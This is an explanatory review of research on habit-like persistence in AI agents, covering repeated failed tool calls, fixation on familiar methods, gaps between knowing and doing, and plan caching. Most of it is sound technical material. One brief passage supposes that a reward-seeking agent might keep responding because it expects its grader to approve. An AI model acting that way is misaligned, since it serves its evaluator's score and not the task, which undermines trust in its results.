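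The small model behaved much as Miller and colleagues' habit-strength rule would predict, since repetition made an action more likely regardless of the reward. But the model's weights did not change during the test, so a new conversation would have erased the preference. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from learning to imitate text. Training the small model with rewards reduced the copying. When a button had at most ten extra appearances, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but that share stayed high after many repetitions.

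The large model had a different fault. Over 50 turns, it tried only about 65% of the buttons and settled on the best of those. It was responding to reward when it pressed one button repeatedly, though this could look like a habit. When the researchers made it try every button first, it did almost as well as a standard algorithm designed for such games.

Later models also settle early on one option. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek chose between two options that gave rewards equally often. At one setting, DeepSeek and people both chose the first option half the time on average, but the standard deviation was 0.45 for DeepSeek and 0.18 for people, which means that most DeepSeek runs stayed almost entirely with one option. This did not reduce the expected reward, because the options were equally good. When one option was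 better, the models found it but rarely rechecked the other, which would matter if the odds changed.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents often use software tools by writing short commands called tool calls. When a call fails, developers usually add the call and its error message to the context and let the agent try again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this helps six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Gumaan took correct calls, introduced a mistake such as a missing argument, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after the failure was added to its context. Among four candidate calls, the faulty one's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

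To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of learning that it failed

For the smallest model, the total effect was 23.9, of which 21.7 came from the presence of the text and 2.2 from the news that the action had failed. The second figure should have been negative, since news of a failure ought to discourage another attempt. Overall, the presence of the text accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second set of tasks, which involved repairing short programs, error messages slightly reduced repetition, but the presence of the text increased it by far more.

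Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks with different ways of handling failures:

| After a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context shows the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Software deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
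| Context shows the call and the error, but software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed action from the context was worst because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. The agent always wrote its most likely next word, so it made the same mistake again. The earlier action was no longer there to copy, so the repeat came from the model's weights. With so few tasks, the instruction's effect on repetition could be chance. Blocking repeats didn't help the agent solve more tasks.

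Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line through all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion weights, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because it ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out.

#### Larger agents

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B usually benefits from a record of its past actions. They sampled the model's next action at 300 points in its runs, with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

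This looks like the reverse of Gumaan's result, but the actions in the two experiments had different sources. Gumaan inserted mistakes that the models were unlikely to make themselves, whereas the calls in *DeLoop* were the agent's own, so removing the record returned the agent to the situation in which it had chosen them. Both experiments show that deleting an action can lead the agent to repeat it. The 3.3% figure suggests that a model of this size is much less prone to immediate copying, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

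Over whole tasks, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result at least once in 29% of runs. This rose to 57% when it had to summarise its history to save space. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated itself least of the Gemini models when it had the full history, but summarising nearly tripled its rate. An agent whose summary has lost a search has good reason to run it again, so many of these repeats are not fixed responses. Repeats are harder to justify when the earlier call is still in context word for word, as happened in 25% of Qwen3-8B's runs.

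Chen, Singh and colleagues reduced repetition by retraining the agent. They paired each useless repeat with the next non-repeating action in the same run and trained the agent to prefer that action. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a repeat fell from 57% to 6%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Repetition in this smaller model may have been mostly a sign that it was stuck. The training helped Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

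Repetition after failure also occurs in Google's larger models. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), 13 of the 47 failed Gemini 3 Pro Preview runs examined involved repeating invalid actions despite explicit feedback. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time, but in 2–6% when it planned ahead. Planning may help the agent avoid repetition, but an agent that has already planned its steps also has fewer occasions to react badly to a failure.

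### Familiar methods for changed problems

An agent can also repeat a method without repeating any particular action. Psychologists use the term "mental set" for people's tendency to stay with a method that has worked, even when a new problem has a quicker solution. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The models were given sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need several steps, before sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where one can ignore the sevens. Seeing the longer problems first mostly improved accuracy and didn't change the number of steps in correct answers. The study used only six problems in each condition, so it is weak evidence of any fixation.

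Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger effect in *MemTrapBench*, using 1,050 conversations written to mislead. In one, the model solves several puzzles by combining four numbers to make 24, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It then gets the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, which need a factorial (4! = 24). Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved this puzzle without the earlier conversation but not with it in context. Across the benchmark, the conversations lowered Gemini's average score from 85 to 61 out of 100, and Qwen3-30B's from 82 to 71.

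The misleading content of the earlier conversation, rather than its length, lowered the scores. For one group of problems, in which a rule from an earlier task no longer applied, the average score was 92 without any history, 94 with a similar but harmless history and 31 with the misleading one. Telling Gemini to check whether earlier material still applied raised its score on a sample of the benchmark by about 12 points, so the model could adapt better than it had been doing. Some apparent fixation may also be a reasonable guess about what the user wants, since a run of puzzles solved by basic arithmetic suggests that only basic arithmetic is acceptable.

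#### Answers stored in the weights

The misleading conversations have no effect once they leave the context. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) studied responses stored in the weights by using familiar riddles and altered versions of them, each in a new conversation. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 84.9% of 30 real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. 100 people answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly.

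The researchers also gave each model the start of each real riddle and asked for the rest. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they remembered better, but less likely to answer the altered versions of those riddles correctly. This suggests that a familiar cue brings up a stored answer. But both versions ask how the event is possible, which hints at a puzzle, so a model trying to give the asker what they want might look for a trick in the altered version too.

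Gemini 3.1 Pro did not look for a trick in most of the altered riddles, but each of the other eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still looked for one in more than a third. All nine answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning first might have helped, but in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to familiar school problems often cut the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, two older models that reason at length before answering, by more than 60%.

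Associations from training can influence actions too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a key with no use in the task affected an agent's moves through a grid. The paper proposes that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. Langosco and colleagues studied game-playing agents that collected useless keys, but those agents had learned to do so through being rewarded for opening chests.

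### Knowing without doing

A rat that refuses pellets but still presses for them seems to know something that its pressing does not reflect. Researchers on language models describe a similar mismatch as a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states or computes the right answer and then acts differently. Schmied and colleagues measured it by asking the largest Gemma 2 model to score each button before pressing one. A common form of the score is

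average reward so far + c√(ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far, n is how many of them were on this button, and c sets the value of exploring. The second term favours buttons that the player knows little about, and an untried button comes first.

The model identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. These two choices differ only when the highest-scoring button is untried, so the model's failure to act on its calculation was mostly a failure to explore, not persistence with an action that had stopped being rewarded.

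Newer models can identify problems and still perform poorly, a gap that looks even less like habit. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks. Before ordering each week, the models had to explain what they thought was happening. They correctly named 84–88% of hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week. Yet two of the four did worse overall than a simple rule that ignored all the warning signs.

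When port congestion coincided with rising demand for several weeks, 34–43% of the weeks that the models diagnosed correctly still ended with empty shelves. In some of those weeks, no order could have kept the shelves stocked. The two models with the worst overall results ran out of stock least often in correctly diagnosed weeks, because they responded to the problem but misjudged the cost and spent too much on protection.

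#### What reasoning changes

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal in a small grid. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is then

(expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken)

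with both averages taken over the positions where the agent might be. The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate move and 0.268 when the model reasoned first. The estimates of its position became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of where it was does not explain the improvement.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. Predictions based on them matched the model's choice among four moves 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect a better estimate of what the model valued.

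Tracking the model's preferred move as it reasons gives more direct evidence. Across 1,276 decisions, this preference changed six times on average before settling about halfway through the reasoning, so the final move was often not the first one the model favoured. Still, in three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. It could not have been copying earlier moves, because its context contained none.

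### A devaluation experiment for a language-model agent

The strongest current models may do better on these tests, since the studies used earlier models and few compared the same model with and without reasoning. But even perfect scores would not show whether an agent can form a habit, because none of the tests trains an agent to take an action that earns an outcome and then makes that outcome worthless.

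Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and the other at length, by rewarding particular responses to cues. The experimenter would then devalue one outcome, either by telling the copies that the outcome is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. Finally, both copies would respond to the cues without feedback. If the experimenter tells the copies about the change, the text in their context conflicts directly with the response trained into their weights.

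Setting the reward to zero is harder to do cleanly. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule, the agent would learn nothing while the reward was zero. Practical versions would weaken whatever the agent did during that time, perhaps including the trained response. So the agent, like rats, would need to experience the worthless outcome away from the original cues.

The proposal comes from psychiatry, where researchers disagree about why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder persist with pointless actions. The two main explanations make different predictions for the agent:

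| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Both copies persist to a similar degree | Only the long-trained copy persists |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | The agent answers poorly | The agent answers correctly |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

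#### Why behaviour would not settle it

Language models are trained on text reporting that long practice makes people and animals persist. If the long-trained copy persisted and could still name the outcomes, it might have formed a habit, or it might be reproducing the result that such experiments usually report. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask models from other developers to predict the result. If those models predicted it correctly, the copy's behaviour would not show whether it had formed a habit or was continuing familiar text.

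They would also test a "told copy", which gets no training but reads a description of the training in its context. If it behaved like the trained copy, reading about the training would be enough to produce the effect. If it didn't, the experimenter would have to check that the told copy could use such a description on another task, since a small model might fail to follow it. Other goals could also confuse the result. A reward-seeking agent, for instance, might keep responding because it expected its grader to approve.

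Silencing the pathway from cue to response avoids much of this difficulty, because the agent reads the same text before and after. If the agent stopped working for the worthless outcome but kept working for the others, the change must have come from inside the network. Manusky and colleagues used the same logic when they silenced part of the striatum in mice. However, it is hard to find a cue-to-response pathway that is separate from the one for goals. Zhang and colleagues partly managed something similar in one robot policy, but training a language model may not produce separate pathways.

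As of early December 2026, no one appears to have run the full experiment. Højmark and colleagues came close in one respect in their work on graders, but they did not train a response for an outcome and then devalue that outcome. In an earlier experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe, pairs of identical small language models took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model in each pair received rewards that depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This shows that experimenters can give copies of a language model different reward histories and measure a lasting effect, but the experiment did not include a told copy or devalue an outcome.

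## Can a capable agent do without fixed responses?

The claim that capable agents need habits can mean two things. The reuse claim is that every capable agent stores results it worked out earlier and acts on them instead of working them out again. The persistence claim is that every capable agent has some responses that continue after they stop serving their purpose. Only the persistence claim is about fixed responses, because a stored result that the agent drops as soon as its goal changes is not fixed.

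Two imaginary agents show that an agent need not keep repeating a response that no longer serves its goal. The first has a perfect model of its world and unlimited computation, so it plans every action afresh and stores no responses that could go out of date. The second is an enormous table that lists the best action for every combination of goal and situation. All its responses are stored, but when its goal changes it reads a different entry. Nobody could build either agent for any but a very small world, so arguments that habits are necessary have to start from the limits on real agents' knowledge, computation and memory.

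### Thinking takes time and situations recur

The commonest argument is about cost. If planning is expensive and the same situation keeps coming up, an agent does better to store the answer. Suppose planning costs k, looking up a stored answer costs l, and the stored answer is worse than a fresh one by d on average. Storing an answer for a situation that will recur m times pays if

m × (k − l − d) > s

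where s is the cost of storing it. If k is 10, l is 1, d is 2 and s is 20, each reuse saves 7, and storage pays from the third recurrence. If planning is free, k is zero and storage never pays. It doesn't pay in a world that never repeats either, because m is zero.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, show how the price of thinking limits its amount. They treat each simulation of a possible future as a purchase of information at price c, and prove that an agent that buys optimally will on average run no more than

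value of perfect information / c

simulations. In the earlier example of a rat choosing between pressing and grooming, perfect information was worth 0.1. At a price of 0.01 the agent should expect to run at most 10 simulations, and at 0.001 at most 100. As the price approaches zero, the limit disappears.

The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Simulated successes and failures of the second option can keep cancelling out, leaving the agent as unsure as when it began. If each simulation takes little enough effort, the agent should keep simulating, even if its total effort already exceeds what the decision was worth.

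If thinking uses time or other resources, an agent in a world with some repetition has reason to reuse stored answers. This applies to every animal and robot. The agent has much less reason to keep using a stored answer after its goal changes, because it could check for a change first. As in Dezfouli and Balleine's account of action chunks, checking is worthwhile only if the expected loss from not checking exceeds the value of the resources the check uses. Limited resources therefore explain occasional lapses when changes are rare or unimportant. They don't easily explain why an agent would persist after strong evidence of a change, since that evidence raises the expected loss from not checking.

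### Deciding whether to plan

Planning takes time, so an agent has to decide when it is worthwhile. If it deliberates about that, it must also decide whether that deliberation is worthwhile, and so on without end, unless it makes some decision without deliberating. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this regress "Hamlet's problem" and escapes it by accepting a less than optimal decision at the highest level.

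Rational metareasoning is the study of how an agent should choose its own computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses much the same test as Keramati and colleagues' rule, weighing the benefit of each computation against the resources it uses. Making this comparison exactly can be harder than solving the original problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because an agent that reasons directly about the problem finds the same answer with less work, though a little metareasoning can beat both. One quick rule that Hay and colleagues analyse assumes that the agent will run at most one more computation. It tends to stop too early, since it often takes several computations to change the agent's decision.

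An agent can also learn when to plan. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a switch that chose between a fast reactive policy and a planner in five simulated tasks, such as pushing boxes or moving a robot arm around obstacles. The reactive policy consisted of four networks that had learned to imitate the planner on half of the task layouts. The planner worked on every layout, but each step of a plan took half a unit of time to compute and one unit to carry out. The switch's inputs were the networks' uncertainty about the next action, the distance to the goal, the switch's own previous choice, and a short history of all three. Reading these inputs required no search, so the switch could decide whether to plan without planning.

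The table gives the average time to finish, including time spent planning:

| Task | Learned switch | Always react | Best fixed planning length | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

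The switch beat every fixed strategy, and it relied more on reaction as planning required more resources. In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's solutions. As they improved, the switch called the planner less and less, until the agent only reacted. With practice, control passed from planning to stored responses, as in most theories of animal habit.

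The regress argument shows that something other than deliberation must come first, but this need not be a learned response. A built-in rule such as "always search for one second" also ends the regress, without storing past results. Labiosa and Hanna point out that if planning uses no resources, the best rule is to plan every time.

A learned switch could nevertheless make a response persist. If the goal stopped being worth reaching but looked the same, the four networks' outputs would still agree and the distance would keep shrinking, so none of the switch's inputs would prompt a call to the planner. Labiosa and Hanna did not test this. Their planner had a perfect model of the task, and the agent had to finish every plan it started. When they made actions unreliable, the switch mostly stopped choosing long plans, because the agent could not interrupt a plan if an action had an unexpected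 result.

### Learned shortcuts inside a search

Even a planner may need stored judgements. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each player) means considering about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead means about 1.8 billion. A program that can examine only some of these needs a way to choose which moves to examine and to estimate how good a position is without playing it to the end.

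*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that trains a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves. For each position, the network produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then searches by simulating lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high p, that have led to positions with high estimates, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which are usually a better guide to strong moves than p because the search has looked ahead.

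The program plays against itself using π, then trains the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

where z is the actual result of the game. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The first part makes v a better forecast, and the second makes the network imitate the search. If h is the score from which the network computes a move's probability, the second part pushes it in the direction

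h ← h + α(π − p)

If the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.1 and the search settles on 0.6, training raises the move's score in proportion to the difference, 0.5. This update has the same form as the action prediction error in Miller and colleagues' model of habit, but here the network learns to imitate the planner's choice. Better shortcuts then improve the next search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the resulting cycle, in which search keeps producing games slightly better than those the network has learned from, and the new games replace older ones in its training data.

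AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a leading chess program. In 100 games between them, with a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Both programs needed shortcuts, but AlphaZero had learned its own, while people had designed Stockfish's.

This is good evidence for the reuse claim when there are too many possibilities to examine, but not for small problems such as tic-tac-toe, which a computer can search completely. The shortcuts suggest moves that the search can overrule, so they are not fixed responses in the usual sense. But they can go out of date. If AlphaZero's aim became to capture the opposing queen as early as possible, v would still forecast who wins and p would still favour winning moves. A short search would therefore still partly pursue the old goal until the network was retrained, even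 though AlphaZero plans every move. A longer search would find more of the queen captures without relying on the network, if its designers had programmed it to count them.

### A world model is not a plan

Even if planners need stored responses, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that limits the view that such responses are enough by themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it without any internal representation.

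The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in a world with finitely many states. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions. The probabilities that govern what follows each action never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone who only watches how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

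√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this is 0.075 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.024 for goals with 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever works on 30% of tries. The agent meets its goal if it turns left first and the lever then works at most 20 times in 100 tries, or if it turns right first and the lever then works more than 20 times. A competent agent turns right, but it turns left if the threshold is 40 instead of 20. The threshold at which it switches is close to 30, which reveals the lever's reliability.

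Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any such model. They trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered a model whose average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

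The theorem establishes that a general agent's policy contains information about how the world works. Richens and colleagues say that it does not show how the agent uses this information, for example whether it plans. The imaginary table from the start of this section meets the theorem's conditions, so anyone could extract a world model from its entries, yet it only looks up answers. Such a table would be enormous because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. An agent in practice is therefore likely to do some computation when it acts, but this follows from the table's size rather than from the theorem.

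The theorem's conditions also bear on the persistence claim, because an agent that kept pursuing its old goal after receiving a conflicting one would fail at the new goal and so would not qualify as general in this sense. An agent with δ at zero has no responses that persist after the goal it receives changes. However, the theorem assumes that the world's rules stay the same. If the lever stopped working, an agent using the table would keep pressing it, because the table's entries were correct only under the old rules.

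### Stored plans that designers add on purpose

Designers of language-model agents have been adding stored responses to systems that can already plan, mainly to save money and time. In *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025), a small model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation". If the system has stored a plan under that keyword, a cheap model adapts it to the new request. Otherwise an expensive model makes a new plan, and if the plan succeeds, the system removes names and numbers and keeps the rest as a template. Averaged over several sets of tasks, this halved the cost and cut the time by 27%, while keeping about 97% of the accuracy of always using the expensive model.

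The savings depend on how readily the system treats two requests as the same. On a set of 100 financial questions, a looser match between keywords had this effect:

| Similarity required | Requests that reused a plan | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

This is the trade-off in the compression view, where ignoring distinctions saves effort but causes some errors. On GAIA, a set of varied research tasks that rarely repeat, few requests matched a stored plan at the start. The system still cut the cost from $69.02 to $16.27 with almost no loss of accuracy, because it could reuse plans when it had to replan partway through a task. Tasks that rarely repeat as a whole can evidently still have parts in common.

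Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026), in *AgenticCache*, stored shorter patterns for simulated robots that cook, carry objects or assemble puzzles together. After grasping an object, for example, a robot's next step was to put it in a container 60% of the time. The store scores each possible next step as

times this step has followed the current one × share of the times it was an option that the language model confirmed it

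Each step's score is the number of times it has followed multiplied by its confirmation rate. A step that has followed 10 times with a rate of 0.3 scores 3, so it loses to one that has followed 5 times with a rate of 0.8, which scores 4. Without the confirmation rate, this would be close to a habit that grows by repetition alone. A language model in the background plans from the current situation, corrects the store and can replace the plan under way. Averaged over four sets of tasks and three models, success rose by 22% and the time taken fell by 65%.

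Without the background planner, stored patterns that never changed succeeded only 24% of the time in a transport task, compared with 70.7% for the full system. For instance, a robot would try to grasp an object that another robot had already taken. Even with corrections, robots sometimes duplicated each other's work or blocked each other for several steps before the planner's answer arrived.

These systems support the argument that reusing plans saves computation, since designers with capable planners still find reuse worthwhile. They also show how reuse can make behaviour persist when nothing checks the stored plans. But the designers chose to add the plan stores and could remove them, so the results do not show that capable agents must have them.

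### Keeping stored responses up to date

An agent that stores answers can delete them when their basis changes, check them before acting, or replan when it sees signs that they are failing.

To delete outdated answers, an agent must know what each answer depends on. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user has moved house. The move makes both the old address and any restaurant suggestions based on it out of date, but a search of the assistant's memory may still return the suggestions because they remain relevant to the topic. Wu and Canedo (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, tested deletion with seven language models that stored corrections for rejected requests to a payment service. The service labelled its data with version numbers so the agents could tell when a stored correction had expired.

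Deleting too much hurt performance. When one entry in a table changed and agents deleted everything they had learned from that table, first-try success on an unaffected type of request fell from 67% to zero for four of the models. Deleting only the corrections that depended on the changed entry avoided this. Wu and Canedo also stress that no amount of self-examination would have helped, because the change happened on the service's computers and left no trace in what the agent could see.

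Checking before acting catches changes that were not included in earlier messages. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) studied teams of five language-model agents in which one agent makes a plan and another carries it out. In 15 of 30 runs without checks, the agent carrying out the plan had the revised requirement in its memory but still took the wrong action because it followed a plan based on the old one. This mismatch between knowledge and action looks like that of a rat that presses a lever for food it refuses to eat, though here the cause was a plan that arrived without a record of what it was based on.

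The proposed remedy, PlanFence, stores the exact version of every requirement each plan is based on. Before an important action, it compares these with the current versions. If they differ, the agent gets one chance to replan, and if the new plan is also out of date, the software blocks the action. In 30 tests where a requirement changed after planning, agents using PlanFence completed every task correctly. Agents that refreshed their memory only after choosing an action failed every time.

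The best time to check depends on how often things change. PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however frequent the changes were. Announcing every change to all the agents delayed each action by only 52 milliseconds when changes were rare, but by 1,196 milliseconds when there were 16 changes per action. Very frequent changes can also keep an agent that checks from acting at all. When relevant requirements changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 attempts.

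An agent that replaces a plan only when it fails doesn't need a record of what the plan depends on. *MeCo* (2026), a system for teams of robots, reuses plans from similar tasks and turns to a language model when this doesn't produce a valid plan. But a plan can still work after the goal has changed, just as a rat's lever press still works after the pellets become disgusting to the rat. To catch such cases, the agent must evaluate the plan against its current goal, as the background planner in *AgenticCache* can.

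| Remedy | What it needs | When it costs most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete outdated answers | News of changes and a record of what each answer depends on | When changes are frequent | Dependencies that nobody recorded |
| Check before acting | The same record and access to current facts | When actions are frequent | Changes after the check |
| Replan after failure | A way to recognise failure | When mistakes are hard to undo | Plans that succeed at an abandoned goal |
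| Replan every time | A good model and enough time | When planning is slow | Outdated judgements inside the planner |

Deletion and checking work well for plan caches because each stored plan is a separate item that can be labelled. But a trained network's responses are spread across weights that also serve other purposes, and nothing in those weights records which goal a response once served. The remaining options for a robot policy or a brain are a planner that can overrule the response, or further training, including training on data varied enough to prevent the response from becoming fixed.
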